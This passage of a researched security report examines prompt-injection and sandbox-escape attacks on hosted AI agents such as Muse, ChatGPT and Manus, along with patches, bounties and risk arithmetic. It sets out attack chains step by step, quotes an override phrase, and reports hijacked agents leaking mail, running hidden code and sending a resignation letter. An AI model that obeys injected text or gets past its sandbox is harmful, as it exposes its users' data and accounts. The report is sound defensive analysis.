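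Muse's cloud credentials were thus strongly protected, but one weakly protected credential on the Mac allowed the use of all of them. However well a vendor isolates an agent, its owner needs a credential on some device to give it orders, and that device must be protected as well as the agent is.

### Local attack or real danger?

A zero-day is a flaw that becomes known before the software's maker has a fix. On 22 September, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Meta Muse already has a majorly worrying zero-day security issue* that Meta had not yet commented or issued a patch. Columbus reported later that day that Meta had fixed the app within a day of the disclosure by removing the setting from the public version. Wardle confirmed on Tuesday that the patch worked.

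David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs said the flaw was a local privilege escalation, not a remote exploit. A remote exploit would let an attacker break into an uncompromised Mac over the internet. In a local privilege escalation, an attacker who already has a program on the computer gains powers the program wasn't supposed to have. Wardle replied that this initial access isn't hard to get. A ClickFix lure, for instance, could persuade the user to paste in the one command the attack required.

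Singleton's classification is accurate. In *Meta’s Muse AI assistant has a zero-day*, Arntz (2026) agrees that the flaw couldn't compromise an otherwise clean Mac, but he agrees with Wardle about how likely an infection is. Arntz works for Malwarebytes, which sells protection against such infections, but the malicious skills in OpenClaw's registry are evidence for his view because they relied on much the same trick. Some Muse users would probably fall for it.

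A stronger argument for Meta is that malware on a Mac can steal browser logins and documents even without Muse, so the severity of the flaw depends on what Muse added. Arntz answers that ordinary malware has to find browser data, passwords, documents and chat histories one by one, while a hijacked agent gives an attacker many services and permissions through a single connection that is already logged in. Wardle's demonstrations also included things that ordinary Mac malware would struggle to do, such as locating the phone.

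Even if Anna ran a virus scan and removed the malware, a thief who already had her token could probably keep using it from another computer until it expired or Meta cancelled it.

"Local" therefore describes how the attack begins but is a poor guide to how much damage it does. OpenClaw's maintainers called one of their own flaws "serious, but conditional", which describes this flaw better than either "the ultimate backdoor" or Singleton's reply. The condition was easier to meet here than in SquareX's attack on Comet, which required someone to turn on developer mode and install an extension by hand.

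The number of people the flaw exposed is unclear. Muse passed 2.5 million downloads in its first 13 days, according to figures Columbus cites from the research firm Sensor Tower, but the Mac app was available for only the last few of those days. To be harmed, a Mac user would have had to install the app, pick up malware written for this flaw and then dictate something, all within about five days. Attackers had Wardle's code for roughly the last day of that period. Widespread harm therefore seems unlikely, though users who didn't install the fix may have stayed exposed for longer.

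### What the fix left unchanged

Meta patched the flaw in about a day, while OpenAI took 81 days to fix ZombieAgent. The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, because Meta could delete a setting that no customer needed, while OpenAI had to restrict how ChatGPT opens web pages without making it useless for research.

The patch closed the route to the attacker's server but left the rest of the design in place. There is no sign in the reports that Meta moved dictation onto the Mac, which would have corrected what Wardle saw as the worse mistake. The Mac app still needs some form of login to the user's agent, and malware that obtained that login another way would gain the same control and have the same permissions to exploit. As with OpenClaw, the update doesn't cancel a token that has already leaked.

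The planned Confidential VM probably wouldn't change this. It is supposed to lock out Meta and anyone who breaks into Meta's servers, but the user's own devices must still be able to unlock it. Malware that can act as one of those devices could unlock it too.

Before the patch, Wardle's advice on Muse was "Please don't install". Arntz recommends the same caution with other AI agents and suggests giving an agent no more access than it needs. Limiting Muse's access also limits what a thief can do with its token. Someone who only wants help with email can leave the camera, microphone and location switched off in the Mac app. Those who don't need Muse to read files on their Mac can use the website or the phone app, which this flaw didn't affect.

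Users can also check the audit trail. If it is complete, as Meta says, an attacker's orders should appear in it, and a request for the phone's location at four in the morning would look suspicious. However, users have to think to check the trail, and it shows the damage only after it has happened.

An employer would find Muse's activity harder to notice. Columbus found no mention in Meta's launch documents of an administrator's console or a way to send Muse's records to a company's security systems. An employee can still connect a work mailbox to Muse within a few minutes. In a VentureBeat test with a personal Google account, Muse took nine seconds to add a requested row to a live spreadsheet. The test didn't establish whether a company's controls would have detected or blocked the edit.

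Some companies watch for new agents by checking which apps their employees have authorised through OAuth, the standard approval process that issues a token to a connector. This check misses Muse if an employee gives it an API key instead, because no OAuth approval takes place. The company would have to check who has created API keys, or the records of the service that Muse is using. Muse's credential store can hide the key from the agent, but the employer may not know that the key has left the company.

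## Code execution inside hosted agents, September to November 2026

Wardle took over Muse from the user's Mac without needing to attack the virtual machine on Meta's servers. Reports published between September and November 2026 described how other researchers, at Check Point, Salt Labs and NebuSec, had targeted vendors' servers by misusing the code that ChatGPT, Manus and Muse run there. In November, Meta also disclosed what outsiders had found in Muse through its bug bounty programme.

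### Why a hosted agent runs code

A language model by itself only produces text. If Anna, from the earlier invented case, asks for the total of 200 receipts, a model that answers directly may get it wrong, while a short program will add them up correctly. Hosted agents therefore write programs and run them on the vendor's servers. They also run ready-made software to convert files, draw charts and open web pages. Sheasha lists compiling code, developing new skills and running scheduled jobs among the tasks each Muse machine has to handle.

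Agents write new programs for each task, so vendors can't approve every program in advance. Instead, they let the code run and restrict what it can access. Anyone can open an account and have the agent run code there, so running code counts as a break-in only if the code escapes its environment, or if a stranger's email or web page starts a program in a user's environment, next to that user's files and conversations.

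A running program is also more reliable for an attacker than an injected instruction, because the model might ignore the instruction or warn the user.

### What a kernel, a container and a virtual machine separate

The kernel is the core of an operating system. Programs must request access to the disk, the network or another program's memory through the kernel, which checks whether they have permission. An attacker who controls the kernel can skip those checks and read everything on that system.

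A container is a group of programs that the kernel limits to part of the system. They have their own files, list of running programs and network connection. But all the containers on a machine use the same kernel, so a program that exploits a kernel bug may get out of its container and into the others.

Each virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who takes over that kernel controls only that virtual machine. To reach another one on the same physical computer, the attacker also needs a flaw in the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines and keeps them apart.

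In Muse, a program in the agent's cell must exploit a kernel flaw to reach the credential store, and normally a hypervisor flaw as well to reach another user.

Researchers found ways through both kinds of boundary in 2026. Nebula Security's *IonStack part II* (2026) describes GhostLock, a bug that had been in every major version of Linux since 2011 and let a program escape from a container. Google paid the company $92,337 for it under a reward scheme for kernel attacks. According to ITPro's *Cyber researchers sound alarm over a 15-year-old Linux kernel flaw*, the attack took five seconds and worked 97% of the time. The attack used only ordinary requests that programs make to coordinate their work. Meta blocks some rarely needed kernel features inside Muse's cell, but no vendor could block these requests without breaking normal software.

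Virtual machines are harder to escape, but The CyberSec Guru's *Zapscape* describes a flaw in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, that let someone with root access in a virtual machine reach the physical host in certain configurations. The flaw dated from July 2020, and developers fixed it in July 2026. Neither article connects these flaws to a personal agent.

Criminals may use kernel flaws as well. Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities* reports that in May, Microsoft saw a limited number of real intrusions that might have involved either of two other Linux flaws. Hosted agents have an advantage over OpenClaw here because the vendor can update the kernel for all its users, who don't have to install anything themselves, but the vendor still has to do it promptly. ITPro reports that several long-supported versions of Linux were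 still behind on the April GhostLock fix in early July.

### The package service that ChatGPT accounts shared

Check Point Research, part of the security company Check Point, found a way to pass data between ChatGPT accounts without escaping a container. OffSeq's catalogue entry for Check Point's report, *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox* (2026), gives the publication date as 8 September.

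TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports that ChatGPT ran code in containers that had no direct internet access and couldn't contact other accounts' containers. But programs often need extra software packages, so OpenAI let the containers fetch these from an internal server running Artifactory, a commercial product for storing packages.

Containers from every account could reach this server and could read and write notes attached to its stored items. Check Point wrote a note from one account's container and read it moments later from another's. Data too long for one note could be split across several.

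An attack would have worked as follows:

1. The attacker uses their own ChatGPT account to leave instructions in the notes.
2. The attacker gives the victim a prompt or a shared conversation that tells ChatGPT to check the notes.
3. The victim asks ChatGPT an ordinary question. ChatGPT reads the instructions, gets the data they ask for and writes it into the notes. It also answers the question, so the victim notices nothing.
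4. The attacker's ChatGPT session reads the data from the notes.

In the demonstration, ChatGPT fetched email from the victim's connected Gmail account and delivered it to the attacker's session within a single reply.

The containers worked as OpenAI intended, and the Gmail token stayed where it was stored. The data went from Gmail to ChatGPT, then through the victim's container to a server that OpenAI had provided. OpenAI's check on web addresses, introduced after attacks like ZombieAgent, would not have applied because the attack did not require opening a page on the attacker's site.

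Persuasion got ChatGPT to fetch the email, but the attack also depended on a mistake in the server, which gave both accounts a place they could write to and read from. Check Point calls the hijacked agent a "coerced insider", and TechRadar says the attack relied on persuading the agent "instead of abusing a vulnerability". Both descriptions understate the server's mistake. OpenAI could have prevented this sharing with an ordinary access rule, for example by letting containers download packages but not write notes. Such a rule works no matter what the model has read.

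TechRadar's headline also makes the flaw sound easier to exploit than it was. The victim had to use the attacker's prompt or shared conversation, so the attack wasn't zero-click. The attacker could get only what the victim had typed, uploaded or connected. The reports describe a test by researchers and don't name a victim.

OpenAI confirmed that it had retired the Artifactory server. According to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim's AI Session*, the channel was already gone when Check Point completed its report. Retiring the server closed the route for all users at once, but it didn't make ChatGPT less likely to follow a stranger's instructions.

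The same company had found a different leak in ChatGPT's code environment in March. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a hidden route from the supposedly isolated environment to the public internet. One malicious prompt could make a conversation leak the user's messages and uploaded files, and the publisher of a customised version of ChatGPT could build the same attack into it. An attacker could also use the route to run commands inside the environment. In both cases the isolation failed because the environment needed some connection to other systems, and that connection could carry more than OpenAI intended.

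### The email that Manus ran

Salt Labs tested how Manus handled email from a connected Gmail account, first by sending a message with a hidden prompt. Manus recognised the prompt as malicious and told the user, according to TechRadar. The researchers concluded from Manus's wording that it had begun to follow the instructions before a safety mechanism interrupted it. That wording is weak evidence, because a model's description of its own behaviour isn't always accurate.

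Their next test gave better evidence. They disguised a small piece of program code in an email to see what Manus would do if it didn't recognise the text as dangerous. After several attempts, they found a rare form of disguise that worked. Manus was apparently only decoding the text to show what it contained, but in doing so it ran the code on the server, and the expected output appeared. Manus warned the user only after the code had run.

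The warning could have stopped the attack if Manus had waited for the user's answer before running the code. A warning can't undo what a program has already done, and a program can read a file and send it away in much less time than a person needs to read a sentence.

The code that Salt Labs ran was a basic, harmless statement, although TechRadar used the phrase "potentially disastrous consequences" in its headline. TechRadar doesn't report that the researchers stole mail, captured a token or got out of Manus's environment. The damage in a real attack would have depended on what the environment held and what it could connect to, which the test didn't measure.

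Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* describes a 2025 attack in which injected text made Manus open its internal code editor to the internet and send the attacker the address and password. The attacker could then work directly on the machine. Manus had a tool that could make a private service public, and it could use that tool without asking anyone.

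Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme and says the attack no longer works. It doesn't explain the repair in the passages TechRadar quotes. If the repair only lets Manus recognise this disguise, a different one may work. Manus would be safer if it decoded suspicious text in a separate environment with no user data or network connection, where running the text by accident would do little harm.

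### From a web page to the credential store

NebuSec, also known as Nebula Security, is the company that found GhostLock. In November it showed that a web page could take over a user's whole Muse machine. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats*, reported the attack on 24 November. It had four steps:

1. Muse opens the attacker's web page in its built-in browser and exports it as a PDF. The browser has to load the page to do this, including any scripts on it.
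2. A flaw in the browser lets the page run its own code in the agent's environment.
3. The code reads the user's conversations and Muse's stored memories and sends them to an outside server. It can also change them.
4. A flaw in the Linux kernel lets the code out of the agent's cell and makes it root on the virtual machine, which gives it control of everything there.

By step 3, the attacker has a record of what the user has told the agent. The Egyptian news site El Balad reports that Muse showed no notification and asked for no approval. This isn't surprising, since Muse asks the user about actions that the agent proposes, such as sending an email. Here the agent proposed only making a PDF, and the attacker's code carried out the remaining steps.

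Sentinel, which checks everything leaving the virtual machine, was still running outside the cell at that stage. If the data left by the normal network route, Sentinel must have let it through, as it does with many requests to unfamiliar sites. In step 3, the code could read what was in the cell, but the credential store kept the real passwords and tokens outside it.

An attacker who can change memories could also leave an instruction there for later conversations, as in ZombieAgent, and the instruction might remain after Meta repaired the browser.

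#### What root on the virtual machine added

Step 4 defeated the protections Meta had placed outside the cell. El Balad reports that the researchers reached the credential store, the user's saved files and Sentinel. The surrogates Muse gives its agent then offered no protection, because an attacker could copy the real tokens, which would keep working even after Meta shut down the virtual machine.

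The kernel enforces all of the cell's restrictions, and the cell shares that kernel with the credential store and Sentinel. A working kernel attack therefore gets past the cell, however carefully Meta has configured it.

Meta could have put the credential store and Sentinel in a second virtual machine. An attacker with root in the agent's machine could still have misused the accounts by sending requests through Sentinel, but would have needed a hypervisor flaw to copy the passwords. The extra machines would cost more to run, especially for a product with millions of downloads. Meta's planned Confidential VM wouldn't solve the problem, because this attacker's code runs inside it.

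NebuSec says it did not break out of the virtual machine into the shared server underneath or reach another user's machine. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) describes the earlier flaw in this boundary, which could have let a Muse user into Meta's internal databases. An attacker who combined such a flaw with NebuSec's exploit chain might have got from one web page to many people's data, but nobody has shown this, and Meta fixed the escape before the public could use Muse.

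NebuSec's attack was a laboratory test. According to NebuSec, Muse's developers fixed the flaws before the company published. El Balad notes that Meta had not publicly confirmed the fixes, and that nobody had established whether an attacker had reached any user's data before the updates. NebuSec benefits from the publicity because it sells Vega, the product that found GhostLock. But its report of a kernel attack is credible because it had already earned a Google reward for another working one.

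### What Meta paid researchers to find

On 2 November, Meta reported that it had paid about $1.2 million through Muse's bug bounty programme for 64 valid findings out of more than 630 submissions, according to eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained*.

Meta paid an average of almost $19,000 per finding for the Muse flaws. Across all its products, it awarded more than $4 million in 2025 (Meta, 2025). The news site Parameter puts the number of valid reports at 798, for an average of about $5,000. Meta bases its rewards on the greatest harm it finds that a flaw could have caused, so the higher average suggests that it considered the Muse flaws unusually serious, although it may also have paid more to attract researchers to a new product.

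About one in ten submissions was valid, compared with one in sixteen for the whole programme in 2025. Muse's programme was open only to selected researchers until the launch in September, who probably sent in fewer poor reports than the general public does.

eWEEK describes five findings, which together earned $531,000, or 44% of the total:

| Finding | Reward | Part of the design that failed | Apparently unaffected |
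|---|---|---|---|
| Outside requests passed as local ones | $300,000 | Login check in front of test machines | Isolation of the virtual machines, which the researcher had no need to break |
| Web page imitated messages from Muse's browsing tool | $90,000 | Model, and safeguards on its actions | Credential store |
| Login codes in emails got past a filter | $90,000 | Filter that hides the codes | Credential store, which doesn't cover text in emails |
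| Malicious Android app opened a page inside Muse's app | $50,000 | Protection of the app's own credentials | Cell and virtual machine |
| Attacker on a Mac misused automatic updates | $1,000 | Mac app's update mechanism | Cell and virtual machine |

#### The $300,000 login flaw

A researcher found the most expensive flaw about four months before the launch, when only Meta staff were testing Muse. It was in the software that controlled who could connect to a test machine.

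Requests to the machine came through a proxy that added a header, a labelled line of extra information, and the login check accepted any request that carried it. This was safe as long as only local requests could get the header. Then Meta moved the system behind a second proxy. Requests from outside now also arrived with the header, and the login check let them in.

OpenClaw users had the same problem in January, when a badly configured proxy made requests from the internet look local to the gateway. In both products, the login check used the last program that had handled a request to determine where the request came from. Each check worked in the setup its developers had in mind. At Meta, the company's own engineers changed that setup, so professionals can make this mistake too.

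In this test, the researcher could read conversations and access tokens on machines that Meta employees and engineers were using as testers. NebuSec needed a browser flaw and a kernel flaw to take over one user's machine, but this researcher could reach other people's data without either. As in Check Point's finding, a shared service let an outsider reach someone else's data, which could happen even if the containers and virtual machines were working correctly.

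Meta shut down the service, fixed the flaw and stopped trusting requests just because they seemed to come from the same machine. The last change is the most useful because it should still work the next time the proxies are rearranged. Meta has not disclosed how many machines were exposed, what the tokens allowed or whether it revoked them. eWEEK found no evidence in the disclosure that the flaw affected customers.

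In September, Reuters reported a flaw that may be the same as the $300,000 one, based on an article in The Information. Deccan Chronicle's reprint, *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026), describes a flaw reported through the bounty programme that could have let an attacker into a user's virtual machine. Meta at first rated it at its third-highest severity level, according to The Express Tribune's *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* (2026). If this is the $300,000 flaw, that rating was rather low for one that later earned the programme's largest reward.

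#### Messages that looked like Muse's own

One of the $90,000 findings was a prompt injection. When Muse opens a web page, its browsing tool sends results to the model in messages with a particular format. The researcher made a page whose text imitated those messages. The model treated the text as real tool output and carried out actions that Muse's safeguards should have blocked.

Imitating a tool's messages works because those messages and the page's text end up in the same sequence. Developers can prevent the crudest imitations with ordinary code that strips from the page any characters marking the start or end of a tool message. But a page can also imitate the tone and layout of a tool message in plain words, and no simple rule can remove those words without damaging legitimate text.

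Meta says its classifiers now detect the original attack and 100 variations of it. This is a reasonable check that the repair covers more than one exact wording, but the list of attacks is fixed, and Nasr and colleagues broke defences that had done very well on such lists. eWEEK notes that nobody independent has confirmed the result and that Meta gives no false-positive rate. Without that rate, readers can't tell how often the classifiers also block harmless web pages.

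#### Login codes in the inbox

The other $90,000 finding concerned Muse's filters, which remove one-time login codes from emails because the credential store can't hide them. Without the filters, an attacker who hijacks the agent could use the codes to get into the user's other accounts, as Zenity's researchers did through Claude in Chrome.

The researcher found that specially formatted text got past the filters. eWEEK doesn't explain how an attacker would use this in practice, given that the attacker doesn't normally write the email that contains the code. Some services include text supplied by the person who requested the code, such as a name, which could give an attacker some influence over the message. Other services may happen to use a format that the filters miss.

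A filter like this has to recognise codes from thousands of services, in many languages and layouts. If it is too strict, it removes order numbers and postcodes that the user wants Muse to read. Meta says it corrected the weakness, but a service can change the layout of its emails at any time. A user can avoid the problem for important accounts by getting login codes from a phone app that Muse can't read. However, a reset link in the inbox may still be enough to get into an account without a second factor.

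#### The phone and the Mac

In the Android case, another app on the same phone could make Muse's app open an attacker's page in a web view, a browser window built into an app. This web view had special privileges, and the page could potentially obtain Muse's credentials from it. The attacker might then have been able to act as the user, much as Wardle did with the token from the Mac app, and the protections in Meta's cloud would have treated the attacker's instructions as genuine.

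The Mac finding was separate from Wardle's. An attacker who already had access to the computer could misuse the app's automatic updates to run code with Muse's privileges. These may include access to the user's files, microphone and camera, if the user has granted it.

Both attacks require the attacker to already have some access to the user's device, yet Meta paid fifty times as much for the Android flaw as for the Mac one. The difference is partly justified, because an app that obtains another app's credentials has broken a boundary that Android is meant to enforce, and a Mac separates programs less strictly. But Wardle had shown in September how much malware on a Mac can do through an agent, and a $1,000 reward gives researchers little reason to keep examining Muse's Mac app.

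### Real conversations made public without an attack

No report of these findings identifies an attack on a real user. However, eWEEK reports that Meta paused Muse's sharing feature after sensitive AI conversations became publicly discoverable. It doesn't attribute the leak to an attacker or to a flaw in the code environment. A container or virtual machine can't prevent such a leak, because a sharing feature is meant to make data available outside them.

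## What a patch repairs and what it leaves

Vendors use the word "fixed" for repairs that protect users to very different degrees. Meta permanently deleted a setting to fix the flaw that Patrick Wardle found in Muse's Mac app. To fix another flaw, which let a web page imitate Muse's browsing tool, it had classifiers look for the imitation, but they can miss future attempts.

### Kinds of fix

Removing a feature or setting gives the firmest guarantee. Malware can't redirect Muse's dictation through a setting that no longer exists. The guarantee covers only that route, and only updated copies of the app. Vendors can rarely use this fix, because customers want most of the features that attackers misuse, such as reading mail.

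Retiring a service has much the same effect. After OpenAI shut down the package server that Check Point had used to pass mail between ChatGPT accounts, nobody could leave data there for another account. But the containers presumably still get their packages from somewhere, and the replacement needs the access rules that the old server lacked.

A hard boundary keeps the feature but blocks part of it in code. Perplexity's block on local files applies regardless of what Comet's model produces, so a more persuasive email doesn't help the attacker. The code can still have gaps, as Zenity's bypasses showed, but once programmers close a gap it stays closed, because the code treats the same address the same way every time.

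A patch that adds a confirmation prompt guarantees less. OpenClaw's control page now requires confirmation before it connects to a new gateway, but this doesn't ensure that the user reads the prompt, or even that the user is the one who confirms.

A filter for a known attack technique guarantees at most that the vendor's test examples no longer work. Retraining the model usually doesn't guarantee even that, because a model can respond differently to the same text on different runs. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained the Atlas browser's agent against newly found attacks. The training should make the agent less likely to obey them, but OpenAI doesn't report how often the attacks succeeded before and after the update.

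### How small failure rates add up

Suppose a filter or a retrained model lets 1% of malicious emails hijack an agent. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred such emails succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 63%.

A better patch might cut the success rate to 0.1% per email. An attacker who sent a hundred emails would then have only about a 9.5% chance of succeeding at least once, but sending a thousand would bring the chance back to 63%. The patch makes the attacker do ten times as much work. That helps a lot if each attempt takes a skilled person an hour, and much less if a program writes and sends the emails.

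It matters whether each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others. The 1% could also mean that one user in a hundred has a setup that always fails and the other 99 have setups that never do. An attacker would then gain nothing by sending the same user a hundred emails instead of one, and would do better to email a hundred different people.

The benefit of a second filter depends on the same assumption. If two filters each stop 95% of attacks and fail independently, 0.25% of attacks get past both (0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025). The failures are independent only if a message that gets past one filter is no more likely than any other to get past the second.

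Two filters often miss the same attacks. Their developers may have trained them on the same published attacks or built them on the same language model, and both may classify messages by their wording. Suppose 4% of attacks look like routine company policy and neither filter catches them, while each filter independently misses another 1% of all attacks. Each filter stops 95% of attacks, but together they let through slightly more than 4%, about sixteen times the 0.25% that two fully independent filters would let through. An attacker who knows about the weakness can send only messages that look like company policy, and all of them will get through.

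A second layer of defense helps more if it works differently from the first. A rule that the agent may send mail only to saved contacts doesn't depend on the wording of a stranger's email, so it still applies when that wording fools the filter.

### The case that prompt injection will stay open

Programmers have almost eliminated some kinds of flaw. SQL injection, the database attack that Willison named prompt injection after, is now rare on websites. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (8 December 2025), David C argued that prompt injection may well not become rare. He is a technical director at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government body that advises on computer security.

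A database can keep instructions separate from data, but a language model has no built-in distinction between them that a programmer could enforce. Filters, special training and markers around outside text are attempts to add that distinction afterwards. They can make an attack less likely to work, but David C sees "a good chance" that prompt injection will never be properly mitigated in the way SQL injection was.

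David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Separate permissions could in principle have fixed Hardy's compiler, but he doesn't think anyone can fix a model's confusion, so he wants developers to limit what a confused model can do. He recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's, a rule that came out of an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, Anna's agent in the earlier invented case would not have been allowed to search her mail or send any while it was reading the stranger's message.

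David C's claim is about models, but a system built around a model can sometimes keep instructions and data apart even if the model can't. CaMeL does this for tasks that an agent can plan in advance, so prompt injection may be preventable for only some tasks.

He also recommends watching for failed attempts, because an attacker will probably need several tries to refine an attack. Suppose again that 1% of attempts succeed, and that the vendor notices 5% of the failures and locks the attacker out. Each attempt then has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 4.95% chance of getting the attacker caught. Even with unlimited attempts, the attacker's chance of succeeding before being caught is only 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0495), or about 17%. Monitoring can therefore limit the attacker's overall chance of success however many attempts they make, which a lower success rate alone can't do. It works less well if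 the attacker can open a new account after each lockout or practise where the vendor isn't watching.

He also fears that as companies add language models to most of their software, they will face a wave of breaches like the one caused by SQL injection. Those attacks were first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when many websites had come to depend on SQL databases and few had protected themselves. If he is right about the models, a new wave could be harder to end. Better default settings and programming methods ended the last one, but no equally reliable method exists for prompt injection.

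#### OpenAI's statement and what followed

On 22 December 2025, two weeks after David C's post, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company compared it to scams and social engineering, which deceive people instead of breaking into systems. It still expected to keep reducing the risk by finding attacks before criminals did.

To find prompt injections that work against its Atlas agent, OpenAI trained a language model to attack it. The attacking model writes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which shows how the agent would respond, including the agent's private reasoning. The attacker uses this to revise the injection, sometimes several times, before producing a final version. In one test, it planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the user's chief executive a letter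 of resignation.

OpenAI has an advantage over outsiders in finding attacks because it can see the agent's private reasoning and usually has more computing power. But it has to find every kind of attack that matters, while a criminal needs only one. It evidently hadn't found them all by the December update, because Zenity reported its attacks on Atlas the following month.

The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects that comparing prompt injection to scams is misleading. One important difference is that people vary, whereas a vendor gives the same model to a very large number of users, so a message that hijacks one user's agent has a good chance of hijacking another's. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reports that experts called the risks "a feature not a bug". This description is reasonable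 because people want agents that can find instructions in ordinary text and act on them.

OpenAI's position moved closer to the NCSC's in March 2026. It warned that filters on incoming text usually miss fully developed attacks, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. It compared an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will deceive the worker, so the company limits how much the worker can refund. OpenAI suggested that a maximally intelligent model would resist such deception better than a person, but added that using one would not always be practical or worth the cost.

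Government advice also stayed cautious in 2026. In May, the NCSC and partner agencies in other countries published the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which tells organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that the centre also wants organisations to be able to shut an agent down quickly if it behaves unexpectedly.

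Others in the field still considered prompt injection an open problem. In June, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a group that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, called it an "unresolved problem". In December, *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail* (Constantin, 2026) quoted the company's chief, Mick McNeil, as saying that no vendor could honestly promise to catch every injection.

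### Browsers are never finished either

The best reply is that nobody has finished patching browsers or operating systems, and people are right to use them anyway. The GhostLock flaw was in the Linux kernel for about fifteen years, but hardly anyone would conclude that Linux was useless during that period. People accept some risk because the software is useful, vendors fix many flaws before criminals exploit them, and other protections limit the damage. OpenAI draws on the same experience when it recommends continuously testing real systems and shipping fixes.

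An agent can be worth using even if its maker cannot rule out prompt injection. Its value depends on how often attacks succeed and how much harm a successful one does. In published tests, attacks succeed considerably less often against newer models, which is a reason to keep patching.

Patching ordinary software hinders attackers more than retraining a model does. Once programmers fix a kernel bug, an attacker needs a different one, which can be expensive, as Google's reward for GhostLock shows. To get past a retrained model, an attacker may only need different wording, which a program can search for automatically.

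A browser agent can also carry data past the same-origin policy, so a mistake by the agent can do more damage than most malicious pages could alone. People tolerate card fraud partly because banks cover much of the loss, but Stripe's terms for Link make the user responsible for what a connected agent buys.

The comparison with browsers therefore justifies some agents better than others. If an agent can only read a calendar, the worst result of a hijacking is a leaked calendar, and many people would accept a small chance of that. The same chance is much harder to accept for an agent that can read the whole inbox, send mail and spend money. David C similarly advises against using a language model in a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

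### Fixes that users cannot check

OpenAI gave the retrained Atlas agent to all Atlas users. The fix is on OpenAI's own servers, so users don't have to install an update, whereas OpenClaw users who forget to install one can stay exposed.

The disadvantage is that users can't check the repair. Anyone can read the changes to OpenClaw's code and see which version is on their computer. ChatGPT's users can't see whether OpenAI's servers have a particular fix, how it works or whether a later change has undone it. Even Radware, which found ShadowLeak, says OpenAI didn't tell it about the repair at the time.

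An outsider can test a patch by repeating the original attack. For an ordinary bug, a few failed attempts are fairly good evidence of a repair. Prompt injection takes more testing because the attack may have failed some of the time even before the fix. If it used to work half the time, the chance of ten failures in a row would be 1 in 1,024 if nothing had changed, so something probably has. But the tester would need about 300 attempts without a success to be 95% confident that the success rate is now below 1%.

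Even 300 failures would be evidence about only one message, because the vendor might have added a filter that recognises the researcher's text and little else. A new model can also be worse in some way than the one it replaces, as Anthropic found with Opus 5.5, so results from March may not hold in September. Vendors could make their claims easier to assess by publishing attack success rates before and after each fix and by letting outsiders test new variations.

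### What Google found on public web pages

The argument about acceptable risk depends partly on how often criminals try these attacks. In April 2026, Google published a study of prompt injections on the public web. Its researchers searched Common Crawl, an archive that adds a snapshot of two to three billion pages each month, for common phrases from known injections. They then had Google's Gemini model judge the purpose of each suspicious passage and reviewed the results by hand.

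The second and third steps were necessary because most of the initial matches were harmless. Many came from research papers and articles about prompt injection. A filter that blocks known phrases would be a nuisance because it would stop an agent from reading about the subject.

Most of the real injections weren't attempts to steal. Some were pranks that told an AI to change its tone, and others asked it to add useful context to a summary. Businesses tried to get assistants to recommend them over competitors. Some site owners wanted to keep AI agents away, and one tried to lure the agents to a page that never finishes loading.

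Google found a small number of injections meant to steal data, and several sites with commands that would delete the files on a user's machine. These attempts were crude, and many looked like experiments. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025, and concluded that attackers had not yet adopted them on a large scale.

That conclusion is probably right for the pages searched, but the method was better at finding crude attacks. A search for phrases such as "ignore … instructions" will miss injections that look like normal office messages, which OpenAI considers the most effective kind. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media, any page behind a login, and private email, which ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent used. The study is good evidence that sophisticated injections weren't common on ordinary public pages, but it provides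 little evidence about inboxes.

Google repeated the search on several snapshots and found that malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the number of cases, so the increase could come from a few additional pages. It expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated because agents can now do more for an attacker, and attackers can use agents to automate their work.

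### The Instagram takeovers

The clearest real attack on an AI agent's access in 2026 involved Meta's support assistant rather than a user's personal agent. Attackers took over other people's Instagram accounts through the assistant, which Meta used to help people who were locked out.

Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video in which an attacker connected through an internet address near the account owner's home and asked for a password reset. The attacker then told the assistant to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, and the attacker used the code to set a new password. Accounts belonging to the Obama White House and a senior member of the US Space Force briefly displayed pro-Iranian images. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reports that the cosmetics retailer Sephora was also a victim.

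The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected and date the breach to 17 April. Meta discovered it more than six weeks later, on 31 May, the day word of the method began to spread on Telegram. SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* notes that the number of people affected may be lower, because Meta counted accounts that someone had probably entered after a reset through the tool, and in some cases that person may have been the owner.

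Meta told Nebraska's attorney general in its *Incident Notification* (2026) that the assistant worked as intended, but a bug elsewhere kept the system from checking whether the new email address belonged to the account. If so, training the assistant to recognise manipulation would have been the wrong repair, since simply comparing the new address with the one on file would have stopped the attack.

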